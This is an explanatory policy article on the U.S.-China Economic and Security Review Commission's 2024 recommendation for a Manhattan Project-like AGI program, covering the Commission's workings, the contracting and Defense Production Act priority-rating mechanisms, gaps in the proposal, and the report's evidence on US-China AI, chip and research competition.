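# The 2024 US–China Commission recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AGI

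## The Commission and what its recommendations can do

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises the United States Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The proposal came first among the 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission cannot make law, fund a program or give orders to a federal agency, so the recommendation could take effect only if others acted on it.

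Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a single AI system that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. The AI products on sale in late 2024 fell short of this. They could write, program and pass examinations, but they failed at many tasks that people find easy. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI, and the Commission supplied its own definition.

Compute means computing power. Developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model performs well on vast amounts of data, and to run the finished model for users. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Governments take an interest in compute because it is the most tangible ingredient of AI, and officials can buy chips, give a data center priority for supplies, or stop a shipment.

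Export controls can stop shipments by requiring a licence to sell or supply certain technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of the licensing, and in October 2022 it began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In its 2024 report, the Commission proposed to hold back China's AI as well as advance America's. Its fourth key recommendation was that Congress fund more experts and enforcement agents at the Bureau, and require the Bureau to give congressional committees the details of certain sensitive licences within 30 days of granting them.

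### The wartime project

The Manhattan Project was the American program, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build one first, and in 1942 the Roosevelt administration gave the work to the Army, which put General Leslie Groves in charge. The government chose the goal, paid for the work and claimed priority for scarce materials, while firms such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract. Groves told most workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks, and most members of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose. Soviet spies still learned a good deal about the project. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 130,000 people, at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Hanford and many smaller sites, and by the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, or nearly $30 billion in 2024 prices. The first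 test took place in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan the following month. Germany had already surrendered, and American investigators had found in late 1944 that its scientists were not close to building a bomb. Someone who invokes the Manhattan Project may mean its speed, budget, secrecy or state ownership, and a program could copy one of these without the rest.

### Twelve commissioners, four party leaders

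Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000, in that year's defense policy act. It had just agreed to grant China permanent normal trade relations, which opened the way for China to join the World Trade Organization. Until then, members had debated China's trade status every year and used the debate to raise complaints about human rights, trade practices and security. The permanent grant ended the annual debate, and the Commission was partly a replacement for it. Randall Schriver, the Commission's current chair, explained its origin in the Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026), a recorded panel, by saying that Congress "didn't trust two entities: China and the US administration". He credited the line to his vice chair, Michael Kuiken. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations*, its list by year, the ninth key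 item for 2024 is to repeal the permanent status, on the ground that repeal could bring back annual reviews.

Under the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Charter*, the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the two party leaders in the Senate each choose three members, although the president pro tempore formally makes the Senate appointments. Members serve terms of about two years, and leaders may reappoint them. Commissioners must have expertise in national security and in relations with China. They are not members of Congress, but several have worked at senior levels of government. Kuiken spent two decades as a Senate aide and was national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. Schriver was an assistant secretary of defense. Another commissioner, Leland Miller, co-founded and runs China Beige Book, a firm that collects data on the Chinese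 economy.

The usual result is six Republicans and six Democrats. That balance guards against party bias but much less against a shared view of China. Schriver told the same panel that the first commissioners were extremely hawkish compared with Congress and the public, and were more concerned with human rights and labor than with China's armed forces. He said the Commission "hasn't budged an inch" since. By his account, Washington moved toward the Commission's position. Agreement between its Republicans and Democrats is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who started with different views of China.

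The law directs the Commission to examine the national security implications of trade and economic ties between the United States and China. Congress requires every annual report to discuss eleven areas, including weapons proliferation, currency policy, cyber operations, the Chinese military and the safety of imported food. The list does not name AI, but AI falls under broader headings such as technology transfer and the adequacy of export controls. A large American program to build AI is not closely related to trade with China, but the charter permits such a proposal because the commissioners may recommend action by Congress or the president in response to harm to national security.

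### How a year's work becomes a report

Commissioners begin by choosing subjects for hearings. They usually hold six a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, as Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with him and Miller. They look for problems that are still some years off because they believe congressional offices only have time for the most immediate crisis. This helps explain why a China commission took up AGI. It also means the commissioners often work with forecasts, which are harder to check than reports of what China has already done.

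The charter gives the commissioners considerable power to gather information. They can take testimony under oath and request information directly from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency or any other department. All of them must hold security clearances, and the annual report, due by 1 December, has classified and public versions. A professional staff of about twenty does much of the research, and some of them read Chinese sources in the original. Miller told ChinaTalk that staff members commonly push back when a commissioner wants to make a claim that the evidence does not support. He was describing his own institution, and his description can be tested by checking how well the evidence in a given chapter supports the recommendation attached to it.

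The Commission held six public hearings for the 2024 report and heard 59 expert witnesses. One hearing covered current and emerging technologies. The other five covered consumer products, the Middle East, trade and investment policy, China's stockpiling and mobilization, and the forces China is building to keep the United States out of a regional war. Commissioners also received classified and unclassified briefings, traveled to Taiwan and Japan, and visited three U.S. military commands.

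The report was current as of 11 October 2024, a little over three weeks before the election that returned Donald Trump to the presidency. When it came out, the Congress it was written for had about six weeks left. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so in practice it was up to the next Congress and the incoming administration to act on the proposal.

All twelve commissioners voted to approve and submit the report. They also agreed on the ten most important recommendations for Congress, with the AGI recommendation first. The charter gives each member one vote and does not require unanimity. Consensus is a custom that the commissioners value because, as Kuiken told the Texas National Security Review panel, it lets a senator cite an idea approved by appointees of all four party leaders.

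The unanimous vote does not show, however, how strongly each of the twelve commissioners supported the AGI recommendation. They were approving a whole report, with 32 recommendations on subjects as different as Iranian oil and online shopping, and a member with doubts about one of them had good reason to vote for the package anyway. Kuiken described the debate over many recommendations as robust, and joked that he would like to write a dissent some day. The vote establishes only that no commissioner thought the AGI recommendation was bad enough to break the custom of unanimity.

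### From advice to a funded program

Commissions that study public policy typically "lack the power to implement their recommendations", according to *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a survey by the Congressional Research Service. The US-China Commission is also advisory, though unlike most such bodies it has no end date and can return to a subject year after year. Congressional committees don't have to vote on its proposals, and the president doesn't have to respond to them.

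Congress can act on some of the Commission's recommendations without passing a law. In one of its 32 recommendations in 2024, the Commission asked congressional committees to hold hearings on a trade coalition with friendly countries, which a committee chairman could arrange. The AGI recommendation was among the most demanding, because the Commission wanted Congress to establish and fund a program.

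That begins with a bill, which a member of the House or Senate has to write or adopt from somebody else's draft. The bill then goes to the committees with jurisdiction, and there may be several, each with its own priorities. Kuiken gave ChinaTalk the example of export controls, which the Banking Committee handles in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee handles in the House, though other committees also claim an interest. If the bill gets out of committee, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

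Many China measures take a shorter route through Congress, as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. *Inching in the Right Direction* (Guenther, Jacoby and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Progressive Policy Institute, calls the NDAA one of the few regular bills that Congress still manages to pass. The version passed in December 2025 ran to 3,086 pages. A proposal attached to a law of that size has a better chance of passing, though often in a weaker form. *The 119th Congress and China* (2025), a commentary from the consulting firm The Asia Group, describes a House proposal that would in effect have banned the Chinese drone maker DJI from American communications infrastructure. After negotiations with the Senate, the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 instead gave a national security agency a year to assess the risk, with restrictions to follow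 automatically if no agency did so.

Even a law that creates a program may not fund it. Congress normally authorizes a program first, which sets it up and permits spending on it, and then appropriates the money. For example, the Commission's charter authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" for the Commission in 2001 and every later year, but that clause provides no money until an appropriations law supplies an amount.

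Appropriations usually run for a single year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), for example, would fund the Commerce and Justice Departments and various science agencies for the fiscal year ending 30 September 2027. When Congress misses its deadlines, funding can stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Related Agencies* describes one such lapse, after which a stopgap law kept three trade agencies at the previous year's level until the end of January 2026. A company deciding whether to build a data center for the government would want firmer assurance. The Commission therefore asked for multiyear contracting authority, which legally allows an agency to commit to purchases over several years. This authority makes long contracts possible but does not provide the money for them. Kuiken said the Commission's later proposals would need funding too.

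After Congress provides the money, agency officials have to choose contractors, hire staff, write orders and defend their decisions, and they do not always do what Congress intended. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, raised the case of TikTok. Congress voted to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, but both the Biden and Trump administrations put off enforcement.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how many of the Commission's recommendations have become law, but less precise assessments are mostly discouraging. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, its notice about the 2024 report, that Congress often does not act on the recommendations. The Congressional Research Service also records the complaint that decision-makers mostly ignore congressional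 commissions. Any China proposal is unlikely to become law, whatever its source. According to The Asia Group, Congress debated more than 800 China-related bills, resolutions and amendments in 2024 and produced one significant law, the one on TikTok.

The commissioners describe the Commission's influence more favorably. Kuiken credits it with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which is aimed at federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, and he recalls turning to its reports for ideas when he worked for Schumer. The Commission could plausibly have influence this way, through a few well-placed readers more than through formal procedure. But Kuiken is an insider selecting successes, he gives no count of the recommendations that weren't adopted, and several people may claim the same idea once a bill does well. Counting laws would also miss some of the Commission's influence, because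 an administration can adopt a proposal under its existing powers.

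## What the recommendation asked for

The AGI recommendation has two sentences and two bullet points. In the first sentence, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to set up and fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The second sentence defines AGI.

The bullet points ask Congress to take two steps. The first is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", so that the work proceeds "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". The second is to direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the government's highest priority rating for industrial production. The Commission described these as two of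 several actions it wanted, but it listed no others.

The recommendation does not mention China. The word "racing" implies a rival, which readers of a report on China would assume is China, but the Commission gave its evidence for a race elsewhere. "Acquiring" is also vague, because in government procurement an agency can acquire a capability by building it, buying it, or paying to use someone else's.

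### Two targets in one definition

The Commission wrote that AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and, in the same sentence, that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher. A system that matched competent professionals in every field of mental work, including law and radiology, would meet the first standard on an ordinary reading. It would fail the second because the best lawyers and radiologists would still outperform it.

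The Commission joined the two halves with "and", so a system has to meet both. Any system that meets the second half also meets the first, so the first is redundant. Read strictly, the Commission was asking for superintelligence, the usual name for AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The Commission's test is even harder, since it allows no exceptions. Most people who use the term AGI set the bar at roughly human level, so "generally defined" is accurate only for the first half of the sentence.

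The first half of the definition is also unclear, because "human capabilities" could mean those of an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist in the world. The commissioners probably did not mean "every task" literally, since that would include plumbing, which would require very good robots.

The choice of target affects how long the program lasts, what it costs and how dangerous its product is. A program that aims to match people could finish years before one that aims to surpass all of them, and its product would be easier to supervise. An expert can check the work of a system at the level of a competent colleague, but has much more trouble checking one that is better than every expert at programming, persuasion and strategy. Congress would have to choose a target before it wrote a bill so that contractors would know what to deliver.

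Some early press reports quoted the second half of the definition with "usurp" where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's PDF has "surpass". "Usurp" would mean that AI systems seize the place of the sharpest minds, a strange goal for a government. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter of the Commission's 2024 report that covers AI, repeats the recommendation and also has "surpass". The most likely explanation is that the Commission corrected a drafting error, though it is unclear whether it did so before or after publication.

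### Contracts that outlast a budget year

The Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal officials from promising money that Congress has not yet provided. An agency that wants a supplier for several years therefore often signs a one-year contract with options to renew, which commit the supplier but let the government choose not to renew.

Existing law allows true multiyear contracts, generally for up to five years. For military equipment, the Defense Department must expect real savings, a steady need and a stable design, and Congress must approve the largest contracts individually. If Congress later withholds the money, the government cancels the contract and pays the supplier a charge, up to a limit set in the contract.

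These conditions suit a missile or a destroyer, which the armed forces may order in much the same form for a decade, but they suit AI badly because developers replace their chips and models every year or two. "Broad" authority could mean longer terms, no requirement that the design be stable, no case-by-case approval, or easier contracts for services such as cloud computing. The Commission did not specify which of these it wanted.

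Suppose a hypothetical data center costs $10 billion to build and the government would pay $3 billion a year to use it. A one-year contract with options guarantees the company $3 billion, and the company bears the risk on the rest of the cost. A five-year contract guarantees $15 billion or a cancellation payment, and a bank will lend against that guarantee. The risk then passes to taxpayers, who still owe money if the chips are obsolete in the third year or the program closes.

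The budget calendar could delay an AGI program even if it had new authority. A stopgap law of 2 September 2026 holds most programs at the previous year's funding level until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars the Defense Department from starting production of new items. The department also cannot begin multiyear purchases that use advance funds to buy parts in bulk, unless Congress later provides money specifically for them. Other agencies face a similar ban on projects that had no funding the year before.

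Under the stopgap funding law, a newly authorized AGI program would have had to wait for a full-year law or win an exception. Congress made one such exception in the same stopgap law, letting the Pentagon spend faster on national security systems, up to about $2.85 billion.

### What a DX rating does

The Commission's second step relies on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense calls for it (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The Commerce Department administers the rules for doing this, called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

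Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports, administers the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Its *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) took effect in August 2024, shortly before the Commission reported, and was the first amendment to the rules in ten years.

A program must be approved before its orders can carry a rating. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*, the secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security can each approve programs. The Defense Department uses two ratings, DO and DX. If necessary to meet delivery dates, suppliers must put DO orders ahead of unrated commercial ones, and DX orders ahead of both (Department of Defense, 2022, notice to contracting staff). The vast majority of Defense Department contracts carry a DO rating, according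 to a one-page industry guide from NDIA, a trade association for defense contractors. Only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating.

A company that receives a rated order for something it normally sells must generally accept it, and it cannot charge extra because of the rating. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must reschedule other customers' work if the rated order requires it, and it must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A DX order for servers therefore becomes a DX order for the chips, power supplies and cables inside them, and then for the materials in those parts. The Act protects a company from claims for damages when it delays ordinary customers to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), that protection is one of the few parts of the Act with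 no expiry date.

For example, a factory might make ten large transformers a month, which data centers need to bring high-voltage power down to a level they can use. At the start of January, its only orders are from electric utilities, for 20 transformers due at the end of February, which will take all of its production until then. An army base then orders six for the same date, with a DO rating. A day later, the AGI program orders 16 for the same date, with a DX rating. The factory has to accept both rated orders.

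| Transformers delivered by the end of February | Utilities (unrated, 20 ordered) | Army base (DO, 6 ordered) | AGI program (DX, 16 ordered) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' orders only | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| After the DO order | 14 | 6 | – | 20 |
| After the DX order | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The factory's output has not changed. The army receives its last two transformers in March. The utilities get eight in March, ten in April and the final two in May, if no more rated orders arrive.

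With a DO rating, the AGI program could still have received 14 of its 16 transformers by the end of February, because only the army's earlier order would have come first. The DX rating gained it two more, so most of the benefit in this example comes from having any rating. A DX rating is worth more at a factory already full of military orders, where it delays another defense program.

That helps explain why the Pentagon gives so few DX ratings. Its December 2022 list has 16 entries, most of them for nuclear forces, missile defense or the president's aircraft and helicopters. The nuclear entries include the Trident missile and its submarines, the Minuteman III and Sentinel missiles, and the B-2 bomber. Three entries are listed only by number, such as Program 390. When two DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, so an AGI program with this rating could delay parts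 for a nuclear submarine.

The recommendation's wording fits this system poorly. The Pentagon's list consists of particular weapons, aircraft and programs, and officials rate orders for them. The Commission wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could include chips, servers, cooling equipment and perhaps power plants.

On a narrow reading, which makes sense, the AGI program gets a DX rating, and its orders carry the rating down the supply chain. On a broad reading, anyone who buys AI equipment would get a DX rating, and the priority would be worth much less. If all of a factory's customers are building AI data centers and all have DX ratings, none of them moves forward in the queue. The Commission's stated purpose, "to ensure this project receives national priority", favors the narrow reading.

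Another limit is that the rating binds only companies in the United States. In 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. An American chip designer would have to put the government's order first when dividing up its supply, but the government could not use the rating to make the Taiwanese factory do the same. The rating would help more with goods from American factories, such as some servers and electrical equipment.

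Another part of the Act, Title III, allows the government to make loans, purchases and other commitments that help companies expand production. The Commission did not ask for Title III, although long contracts might have a similar effect by giving suppliers a reason to build new factories.

The second Trump administration has since used Title III for equipment that data centers also need. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Energy Department offered up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. It relied on a presidential finding that grid equipment, including transformers, is essential to national defense. The money came from a $1 billion fund that has also supported a gas pipeline and coal plants. An administration can therefore treat the power grid as a defense matter without an AGI law.

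### A power that keeps expiring

Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act regularly, and has done so at least 53 times by the count of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It has also let the Act lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025. Congress then renewed the Act three times, for no more than eight months each time. The first renewal ran to 30 January 2026, the second, in the December 2025 NDAA, to 30 September 2026, and the third, in the September stopgap law, to 11 December 2026.

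Some military priority orders could survive a lapse because the priorities system also draws on the Selective Service Act. An AGI program at the Energy Department might therefore be more likely to lose its priority than one at the Pentagon. In either case, a company planning a multi-year data center project could not assume that its orders would keep their priority until the building was finished.

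A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031 but restrict the one the Commission wanted to use. At present, the president can set priorities when he considers them necessary or appropriate for national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency.

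The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. In June, the Ohio congressman Warren Davidson tried to attach it to the annual defense law (Davidson, 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). If the restriction became law, a president could probably still give an AGI program priority by declaring AI competition with China a national emergency. Presidents declare such emergencies fairly freely, but the president would have to make the case in public, which the present rules do not require for a DX rating.

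### What the Commission left open

The Commission named no agency to lead the program. The recommendation mentions only one official, the secretary of defense, whose one task is to provide the DX rating. Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners gave more precise assignments. They wanted an export control task force that would report to the national security advisor and have its own budget, staff, and members from five named departments. They also wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to oversee Chinese involvement in American biotechnology, and the White House science office to draw up a plan for quantum technology supplies. For AGI, they either chose to let Congress decide who would lead or had not decided themselves.

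The missing budget is less significant, because the commissioners did not put a price on their quantum or export-control proposals either. But "Manhattan Project-like" could mean the original cost adjusted for inflation, or a similar share of today's much larger economy, which would be several times as much. The recommendation also sets no deadline and does not mention allies, although the Commission's quantum proposal allows for foreign partners.

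More seriously, the Commission did not say who would own an AGI system that a company trained with public money. The company might keep the system and sell access, share the rights with the government, or hand the system over. The Commission also did not address who could decide how the system was used.

The recommendation included no security requirements, even though it compared the program to the Manhattan Project, which was secret. A thief who copies a trained model's numerical settings, called its weights, and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Without strong security, a US program to build AGI first could therefore supply China with the models it develops.

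The recommendation has no safety conditions. The Commission did not ask for tests before the program trained or released a more powerful system, a way to halt the work if tests went badly, or outside checks of the results. Brevity does not easily explain the omission, since one more bullet point would have covered it. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the definition, which describes a system that would outperform the people responsible for controlling it. The Commission also named nobody to judge whether the program had succeeded, so the conflict within the definition remains unresolved.

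The recommendation leaves open who would own the system and who would run the program, so a member of Congress could read it as a call for at least three quite different programs. No advisory body writes a finished law in two sentences, and congressional committees exist to work out details, but these two questions are too basic to count as details.

On the most modest reading, the recommendation asked for a purchasing program. An agency would sign long contracts with several private laboratories for computing power, research and access to models. The companies would keep their systems and go on competing. The two bullet points fit this reading best, since they concern contracts, companies and supplies.

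In a more ambitious version, the government would pay for and own the data centers, companies would run them under contract, and officials would control who saw the results. This is closer to the Army's wartime arrangement with DuPont, and it fits both the recommendation's comparison to the Manhattan Project and the Commission's emphasis on companies.

The recommendation also permits a single state-run project, which would bring the best researchers and most of the computing power under government command. The Manhattan Project comparison and the phrase "this project" both suggest this, but neither of the Commission's two steps would produce it. A DX rating obliges a company to sell its products on time, but does not give the government control of the company, its staff or its research. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. To take over a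 laboratory, the government would have to buy it or get a new law from Congress.

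## The evidence in the report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put the AGI recommendation at the head of the third chapter of its 2024 report, which compares the United States and China in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The recommendation has no notes, so any support for it ought to be in the chapter's section on AI, which has about 26 pages and 250 endnotes. The section describes AI in both countries in 2024 in detail but does not mention AGI.

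In the text of the chapter, "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" appear only in the recommendation. The closest mention elsewhere is a footnote citing a paper on how China regulates "general-purpose" AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that people use for many kinds of task. The Commission also did not discuss the idea under another name, such as superintelligence or human-level AI. Readers have to infer why Congress should fund a race to AGI from findings about ordinary AI.

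### What a lead is worth

The Commission started from the premise that a country can "tip the balance of power in its favor" by leading in important technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage. This is a lasting benefit of being first, which can arise, for example, when customers would find it expensive to switch to a rival.

In the AI section the Commission made a weaker claim, that leadership in AI "has the potential to reshape the global balance of power", citing a 2023 report from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. It also cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. That figure measures what businesses might gain by using AI widely and does not show that the country that develops AI first would get most of the gain.

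The Commission never argued that AI is one of the technologies with first-mover advantages, and it used the phrase again only about Chinese makers of electric cars. It did describe one such advantage in AI without calling it that. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, has spent two decades developing CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. About four million developers were using CUDA in 2024. As Nvidia sells more chips, more programmers learn CUDA, and programmers who depend on CUDA then want more Nvidia chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, was trying to start the same cycle with its own chips and software, but programmers in China complained of bugs.

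Huawei's phones are evidence against lasting first-mover advantages. In 2019 the United States cut the company off from the licensed version of Android, Google's phone operating system, and Western critics dismissed Huawei's replacement as a copy. Five years later the replacement ran on more than 900 million devices. The Commission reasonably told this story as a warning not to underestimate Huawei, but it also shows how a latecomer with state support and a huge home market undid much of a leader's advantage. Similarly, Japan's Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but by 2022 Chinese producers had 77 percent of the world's battery-making capacity.

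One of the Commission's key findings in the chapter is that the United States and China are "neck-and-neck", with either one ahead depending on the technology. This describes all the emerging technologies together, including batteries. In AI, the Commission found that the United States led in most of the main building blocks, which it listed as advanced chips, computing power, models and data. The key findings on AI also record American leads, so someone who remembered only "neck-and-neck" and the AGI recommendation would think the AI contest was much closer than the Commission did.

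The Special Competitive Studies Project reached the same ranking soon afterwards. Its *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), which compares the two countries in twelve technologies, puts the United States ahead in AI, with China narrowing the gap. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded the project to strengthen America's position against China, so its staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead.

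### Chips and computing power

The Commission's evidence is strongest on chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2024 that Chinese companies were about five years behind the world's leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations. Chinese companies also trailed in memory chips and chipmaking equipment. American companies lead in chip design but rely on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, so the Commission credited this advantage to the United States and "like-minded countries".

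Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910B chip performed up to 80 percent as well as Nvidia's A100 in training language models, and beat it by 20 percent in some other tests. But the A100 came out in 2020, and by 2024 American companies were buying its successor in very large numbers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found that the 910B improved on Huawei's previous chip by less than the company advertised.

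A bigger problem for China was yield, the share of chips produced that work. Chinese factories were making advanced chips on older equipment and had to discard many of them. They could not easily replace the equipment, because Chinese firms made only about 1 percent of the country's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Commission concluded that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in making high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology.

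The report added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does. China could therefore fall well behind commercially and still have enough chips for its armed forces. That matters less for AGI if developing it requires the largest data centers possible, as leading American developers believed in 2024.

The Chinese government was spending heavily to close the gap. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, estimated in March 2024 that state-led investment in chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. Two months later a national fund raised another $47.5 billion, which would bring the total to nearly $200 billion if all of it was new money. But this money was for the whole chip industry, and the Commission did not estimate how much of it went to AI. Analysts expected China to open 26 chip factories between 2022 and 2026,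 most of them for older types of chip used in products such as cars and appliances.

The United States also led in total computing power, though the Commission had no figure for the size of the lead. Chinese government departments planned to raise national capacity from 197 exaflops in 2023 to 300 in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). China's industry ministry ranked the country second to the United States but gave no figure for American capacity. Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, two analysts of Chinese technology, reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Systems of that size were largely out of reach for Chinese companies.

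In cloud computing, where customers rent computing power over the internet, Amazon had 32 percent of the world market, Microsoft 23 percent and Google 12 percent, for a total of 67 percent. Alibaba had 4 percent and Tencent and Huawei 2 percent each, or about 8 percent together. These shares cover all rented computing, including storage and ordinary business software, so they are a poor guide to who can train the largest models.

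Cloud services matter more to the Commission's case as a way around export controls. iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company on a US blacklist, rented access to A100 chips that it could not buy. A company in Australia set up a cloud service using Nvidia's more advanced H100 chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. The controls mainly cover shipments of chips, and in a cloud service the chips do not move. The Commission found that the US government had several partial remedies but no comprehensive legal power over access through the cloud.

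### How far behind were Chinese models?

ChatGPT, which the Commission misnamed "ChatGPT-3", surprised the Chinese AI industry in late 2022. The first Chinese competitors were disappointing. Baidu, China's main search company, launched its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 with recorded examples instead of a live demonstration.

The Commission cited two estimates of how far China still trailed the United States. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the lag at two years or more. Tsai had a reason to be pessimistic in public, since a company that looks far behind is a less obvious target for new export controls, but he also knew the industry well.

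Triolo and Schaefer seemed to disagree. In June 2024 they judged that, by some measures, Ernie and a model from the Chinese company Zhipu were about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so their judgment fits a lag of just over a year, and OpenAI had since moved on. They warned that benchmarks were a moving target for this reason. The evidence in the chapter therefore points to an American lead of one to two years, short enough for a single good Chinese model to change that assessment.

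Counts of models are less informative. The investment group CLSA found that in September 2023 the United States had 50 percent of the world's large language models and China had 40 percent. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in 2024 that China had too many models and that they wasted scarce computing power.

The Commission also cited reporting that Chinese developers relied almost entirely on American open models, which anyone can download and modify. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, a dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies called open-source technology a key reason for China's rapid progress. That month OpenAI cut off access to its models from China, which it could not have done if it had released them openly.

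This finding is among the most important for an AGI program because it suggests that an American lead could pass to China without any Chinese breakthrough. The Commission observed that the United States had no policy distinguishing open from closed models in its competition with China. Yet none of the chapter's six recommendations concerns open models or cloud access.

The Commission found that each country has advantages in data. Chinese companies and agencies collect more, partly through surveillance, which has helped makers of facial recognition software. American companies have better and more varied data because they have customers all over the world.

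To satisfy the censors, Chinese companies also had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a chatbot gave "safe" answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it would refuse to answer. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The Stanford economist Xu Chenggang argued that such restrictions limit what a model can do. This seems plausible for a chatbot that discusses history or politics, but the Commission gave no evidence that censorship makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. It wrote only that censorship "may" constrain Chinese AI.

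### Researchers and research money

The clearest sign that China was catching up was where the best AI researchers worked. The think tank MacroPolo tracked this through papers accepted at a leading AI conference.

| Share of AI researchers working in each country | United States, 2019 | China, 2019 | United States, 2022 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (top 2 percent) | 65% | under 3% | 57% | 12% |
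| Top tier (top 20 percent) | 59% | 11% | 42% | 28% |

The United States still had nearly five times as many elite researchers as China in 2022. But China's share of elite researchers had at least quadrupled in three years, and the American lead in the wider group of researchers had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 14. China had also created more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018. The Commission could have used these figures to argue for attracting foreign researchers or training more Americans, but its AGI recommendation includes neither.

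Chinese researchers published about 575,000 AI papers and American researchers about 359,000, but the American papers had about 50 percent more citations. The Commission rightly gave little weight to the number of papers, since fraud and plagiarism inflate it. The Commission also cited a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that China struggled to spread AI innovations through its universities and industries.

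In 2021, the United States spent $806 billion on research in all fields and China spent $668 billion, adjusted for prices. China used government guidance funds, which mix public and private money, to steer investment into industries such as AI. Three researchers at the Georgetown center found that most of these funds fell short of their goals because of bureaucracy, poor management and fear of risk. The Commission listed "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's weaknesses, but did not explain how an American program with a goal set by Congress would avoid the same problems.

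### Military uses and safety talks

The Commission expected AI to play a core part in Chinese military strategy. Its main numbers came from another Georgetown center study of nearly 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. Of these, 119 were directly related to AI. About 38 percent of the AI contracts were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and 16 percent for maintenance and logistics. Only five contracts were for command and control. The American military was buying AI for similar purposes.

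These systems are built for particular jobs, and none of the categories resembles AGI. But the contracts were unclassified and predated ChatGPT, so, as the Commission warned, they might not include a secret or more recent program. The Commission also described limits on how far China would trust AI. The Chinese military had no data from recent wars of its own to train a system on, and Party leaders were reluctant to give up control over military decisions.

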